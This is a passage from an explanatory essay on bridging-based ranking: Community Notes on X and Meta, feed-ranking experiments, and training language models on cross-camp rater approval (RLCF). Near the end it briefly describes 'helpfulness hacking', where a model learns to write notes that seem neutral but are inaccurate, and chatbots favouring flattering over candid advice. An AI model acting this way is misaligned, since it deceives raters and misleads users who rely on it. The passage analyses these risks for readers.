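Bridging changes whose approval counts, but it needs a signal that already distinguishes approval from disapproval. Suppose a feed applied the same formula to replies, counting 1 for a reply and 0 for no reply. A Democratic senator's post gets supportive replies from 6% of the Democrats who see it and furious replies from 6% of the Republicans who see it. Because the two rates are equal, the model attributes none of the response to viewpoint and all of it to the intercept, so the feed would score a divisive post as if both sides approved of it.

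The method therefore needs likes, helpfulness ratings, survey answers or some other signal that separates approval from disapproval. It addresses a problem that this separation alone doesn't solve. When Milli and colleagues reranked posts by stated preferences, attacks on a user's political opponents stayed about as common as before. A bridging score would have counted the opponents' votes against those attacks. Bridging also differs from Brady and colleagues' Bluesky feed, which showed less from over-amplified accounts but could still show one-sided posts from quiet ones.

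### Notes on X and Meta

Twitter tested its new algorithm by showing users misleading tweets with or without a note. In December 2021, people who saw a note selected by the algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's claim than people who saw no note. For notes selected by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. But Twitter used this survey to choose among several algorithms, so the chosen algorithm's advantage is probably exaggerated. In April 2022, Twitter ran a second survey to evaluate its choice, and the reduction for the chosen algorithm's notes was 26%.

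Nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. In a separate test during ordinary use of Twitter, people who saw a note on a post were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post.

Most notes never appear. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, followed 1,332 notes that people wrote on potentially misleading posts between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 18% reached "helpful" status, 4% were labelled "not helpful", and the other 78% stayed undecided, so the algorithm withheld most notes without rejecting them. Twitter intended something like this when it designed the system, because it considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. But readers of the post see no note whether it was wrong, divisive or merely short of ratings.

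Notes have to wait for ratings, and Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* mentions that critics have often complained about how slowly notes appear. X deliberately causes some of the delay by holding back certain provisionally helpful notes to gather more ratings, but a faster rule would be easier to manipulate.

Meta has copied the system. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads are fully available only in the United States, and the company has begun tests in 16 Latin American countries. People must rate ten notes before their ratings count. A published note adds context to a post but doesn't reduce its reach, so the system leaves ranking alone. Meta says it is still working out how to be transparent about the programme. Unlike X, according to a public comment to the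 Oversight Board (2025), Meta publishes no data that outsiders could use to check participation. It is therefore hard to tell how many of Meta's notes reach the public, or how fast.

### Five rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Notes are short texts that people rate for helpfulness, but a feed has to rank holiday photographs, jokes and arguments, which few people rate. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of whether similar ideas work on feeds. The researchers held a competition for alternative ranking algorithms, selected three entries and added two of their own.

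The researchers tested all five rankers on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, using a browser extension that sent each feed to their server and returned a modified version. They contacted more than 250,000 people. Of these, 17,095 installed the extension, and 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. The researchers randomly assigned these people to one of the five rankers or to an unchanged feed, and surveyed them at the start, just before the presidential election and just before the inauguration.

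In the table, polarization and experience are in standard deviations relative to the control group. An asterisk marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Polarization | Reported experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
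| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, outrage and similar content | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that went against party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that both parties were predicted to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

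Across all five rankers, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, from an average of about 40. Stray and colleagues compare this to undoing two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. But the evidence is fairly weak. The overall index is significant at the 5% level, while the 1.5-degree change is significant only at the 10% level. About half of that change seems to come from people cooling toward their own party, which is less appealing than warming to the other one.

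Only Diverse Approval was bridging in the strict sense, and it used predicted approval rather than votes from members of either party. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, estimated on a scale of 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post qualified if both estimates were at least 3. The researchers did not systematically check these estimates. The two rankers with "bridging" in their names used Google Jigsaw's classifiers, which assess a post's wording, not who approves of it. Add News didn't measure approval either.

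Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect on polarization. However, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a Prosocial Ranking Challenge summary for general readers, acknowledges that the experiment was too small to tell the rankers apart. The result therefore doesn't show that cross-party approval works worse than the alternatives, and the Challenge provides little evidence about real cross-party votes.

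People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD overall, when asked, for example, whether they had made a meaningful connection or seen something that affected them negatively. The Challenging Stereotypes and Add News rankers account for most of the decline. Seeing more news about the other party may be unpleasant, and these rankers may have displaced posts that people valued. Wellbeing did not change (−0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.04).

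Demoting hostile posts may be safer than hiding them. In Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues' experiment, hiding toxic posts seemed to worsen anxiety and depression by 0.15 SD. The ranker that moved toxic posts down without removing them changed wellbeing by 0.003 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.05. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires differed.

Stray and colleagues report that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, where people averaged about three minutes a day in the browsers studied. They describe these as averages over all five rankers, but the supplement gives almost the same figures for the two Jigsaw-based rankers alone. The separate estimates for the five rankers average −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The published figures seem to reflect only two of the rankers, perhaps because the other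 three started a month later and the statistical model could not match them with the control group. One ranker, Diverse Approval, cut time on X by half a minute a day, or about 17%.

The researchers expect larger effects if a platform adopts such a ranker, partly because they could not change feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. People who become less polarized may also share less polarizing material, and politicians and journalists might change what they post if different posts did well. A change in what politicians post is plausible, since European parties told Facebook that its 2018 ranking change had pushed them toward attacks. But creators might learn to imitate whatever the classifier rewards, for example by adding a compassionate sentence to an insult.

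### Demoting partisan hostility

The Stanford-led experiment that moved hostile posts up or down on X, published in *Science* in 2025, found larger effects in less time. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), counted a political post as hostile if it expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

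After a week in which such posts appeared 91% less often, people felt 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party than the control group did. A group that saw more of them felt 2.48 degrees colder than its own controls. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer of these posts were about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale. These emotional differences were no longer significant in the survey after the experiment. Most participants did not notice that the extension had affected their experience.

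The results of the two experiments are broadly consistent. In the Challenge, a ranker that only moved constructive posts up had no significant effect on polarization, while one that also moved hostile posts down did, though the difference between the two rankers was not significant. Feeds may therefore reduce polarization mainly by showing less partisan hostility, whether or not they measure cross-party approval. The 2.11-degree effect that Piccardi and colleagues found is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.15 to 4.06, and it may fade, since they measured it right after a week of treatment.

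Neither version of the feed significantly changed how often people visited X, liked posts or reposted them. Piccardi and colleagues also found that hostile political posts got no more engagement than other political posts, which may explain why demoting them had so little effect on engagement. This finding is exploratory, but it gives some reason to doubt that hostility is always what makes political posts engaging.

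### A feed with a slider

Several members of the Challenge team went on to build tools for ranking feeds on Bluesky. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that one of these tools, MySky, had more than 60,000 users by the end of August 2026. MySky predicts how engaging a post will be and scores how constructive it is. Users move sliders to set how much each score counts. They can also choose where the posts come from and ask why a particular post appeared.

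The constructiveness score builds on Jigsaw's classifiers, so it goes up for reasoning, curiosity and personal experience and down for scapegoating and moral outrage. It isn't meant to reward politeness, and an angry post can still count as constructive. MySky's developers hope eventually to consider who responds well to a post and where those people are in the network, which would make the feed a bridging one in the strict sense.

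The people most attached to political fights can turn the constructiveness slider down. The article does not report whether MySky's users are less polarized or happier with their feeds, and people who seek out a constructive feed are unlikely to be typical users.

### Cross-camp approval as a training reward

Community Notes produces a large public set of ratings from people whose disagreements are known, which chatbot developers rarely have. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using these ratings to train language models to write notes, while people would still do all the rating. Three of the paper's authors work on Community Notes at X or did so at the time.

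They call the method *reinforcement learning from community feedback* (RLCF). A reward model predicts how different types of raters would judge a draft. The system then calculates the intercept those ratings would produce and uses it as the reward. Suppose one draft would get average ratings of 0.9 from the left and 0.3 from the right, and another would get 0.7 from both. If three-quarters of raters lean left, the first draft has the higher overall average, 0.75 compared with 0.70. But in the simplified model above, its intercept is 0.4 and the second draft's is 0.5, so training would favour the second.

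*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) already uses the name RLCF in another sense, for training on citation counts, which don't require agreement between camps. Citations don't reliably indicate approval either, since scientists also cite papers to refute them.

AI-written notes have done well with raters so far. Li and Bakker built an AI writer that searched the web and X, drafted notes and submitted 1,614 of them for rating under the same rules as human notes. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters rated the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, and right-leaning raters rated them about 0.01 higher. A smaller share of AI notes reached "helpful" (13% compared with 18%), but X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes came later and had a median of 22 ratings instead of 51. When the researchers recalculated the scores using only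 people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes, 0.21 compared with 0.18.

R Street Institute's *New R Street Study*, a larger analysis, similarly concludes that the AI writers outperformed people. It covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026, including those of 24 AI accounts.

But Li and Bakker relied on prompts and a series of processing steps that they refined by hand over a month, so their results don't test training on the intercept. X moved closer to that in February 2026, when it began letting experienced contributors request an AI draft, which the system revises in response to feedback. Keith Coleman, who runs Community Notes, described this to Engadget as a route to "continuous learning from community feedback". Neither X nor Li and colleagues have reported comparing a model trained on cross-camp approval with the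 same model trained on ordinary ratings, which would be needed to show that the reward helps.

Optimising for the intercept could also make it unreliable as a measure. Li and colleagues warn of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write notes that seem neutral and well sourced but aren't accurate. Such notes can fool raters on both sides. Large numbers of AI notes could also exhaust the raters and leave them less time to check each one.

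### When both sides agree

Li and colleagues also worry that models will settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style, so they suggest rewarding novelty as well. A reward for approval from both camps gives a writer little reason to take risks, because a remark that delights one side and annoys the other adds nothing to the score. Some blandness does no harm in a correction under a post, but it matters more when someone asks a chatbot about abortion or taxes, because a vague answer that nobody minds may be of little use. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains models to present a range of reasonable views, so that each side can find its own case stated.

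A claim can also be true and unacceptable to one side, and the formula doesn't take accuracy into account. In the simplified example, a correct note that every left-leaning rater finds helpful still needs approval from a fifth of right-leaning raters, even with unlimited ratings. That isn't a high bar, but correct notes on the most divisive subjects may still fail to meet it. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the programme across languages, does cite early evidence that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate, at least in some fields. It also points out that bridging can't correct bias by omission, because raters have nothing to rate if no one writes a note on a false claim.

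The ranking depends on which divide the model has found. X's algorithm gives each rater and note a single number for viewpoint, so it represents one main line of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues found that adding a second number improved predictions only slightly, and according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X still uses a single number to avoid overfitting. Suppose 80% of raters belong to an ethnic majority and 20% to a minority, in equal proportions on the left and the right. A note that the whole majority finds helpful and the whole minority finds insulting gets an average of 0.8 from each political camp. Its intercept is 0.6, the same as note B's, so the algorithm publishes it as a point of agreement.

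If ethnic conflict were the main source of disagreement in the ratings, the model would probably find that divide instead and might miss the political one. Tech and Social Cohesion makes the same point about feeds, noting that the divides differ between Philadelphia, Lagos and Karachi. A company that uses an American left-right scale in other countries could reward agreement across the wrong divide.

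Bridging makes crude vote-stuffing less effective, which gives manipulators a reason to try subtler methods. More left-leaning votes would not help note A, but its supporters could run accounts that rate like right-leaning people until the model classifies them that way, and then use those accounts to approve the note. Eight such votes would raise the right-leaning average from 0 to 0.8 and the intercept from 0.3 to 0.7. A well-organised camp can also block notes by withholding its approval. *Gaming Consensus* (2026), which studies coordinated manipulation of the core algorithm, lists some of the defences that X has added, including a search for groups of accounts that rate together and a model that predicts whether a note's status will flip. These defences make manipulation harder, but any defence that discounts people for voting alike also risks discounting people who really agree.

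Bridging is least useful against harms that both sides welcome. In the restaurant example, the flattering reply scored 0.9 on predicted thumbs-up and the candid one 0.4. If Democrats and Republicans equally enjoy praise for their business plans, the replies' intercepts are 0.7 and 0.2, so the flattering reply still leads by 0.5. Bridging would discourage a chatbot from telling a Democrat that Republicans are fools, provided some Republicans rated the reply, but it would not discourage the chatbot from telling a member of either party to go ahead with the restaurant.

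When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, a more useful divide might be the one between the user and the person they quarrelled with. A reply that tells the user they owe no apology would seldom win approval from both, but a chatbot's thumbs buttons record only the user's opinion.
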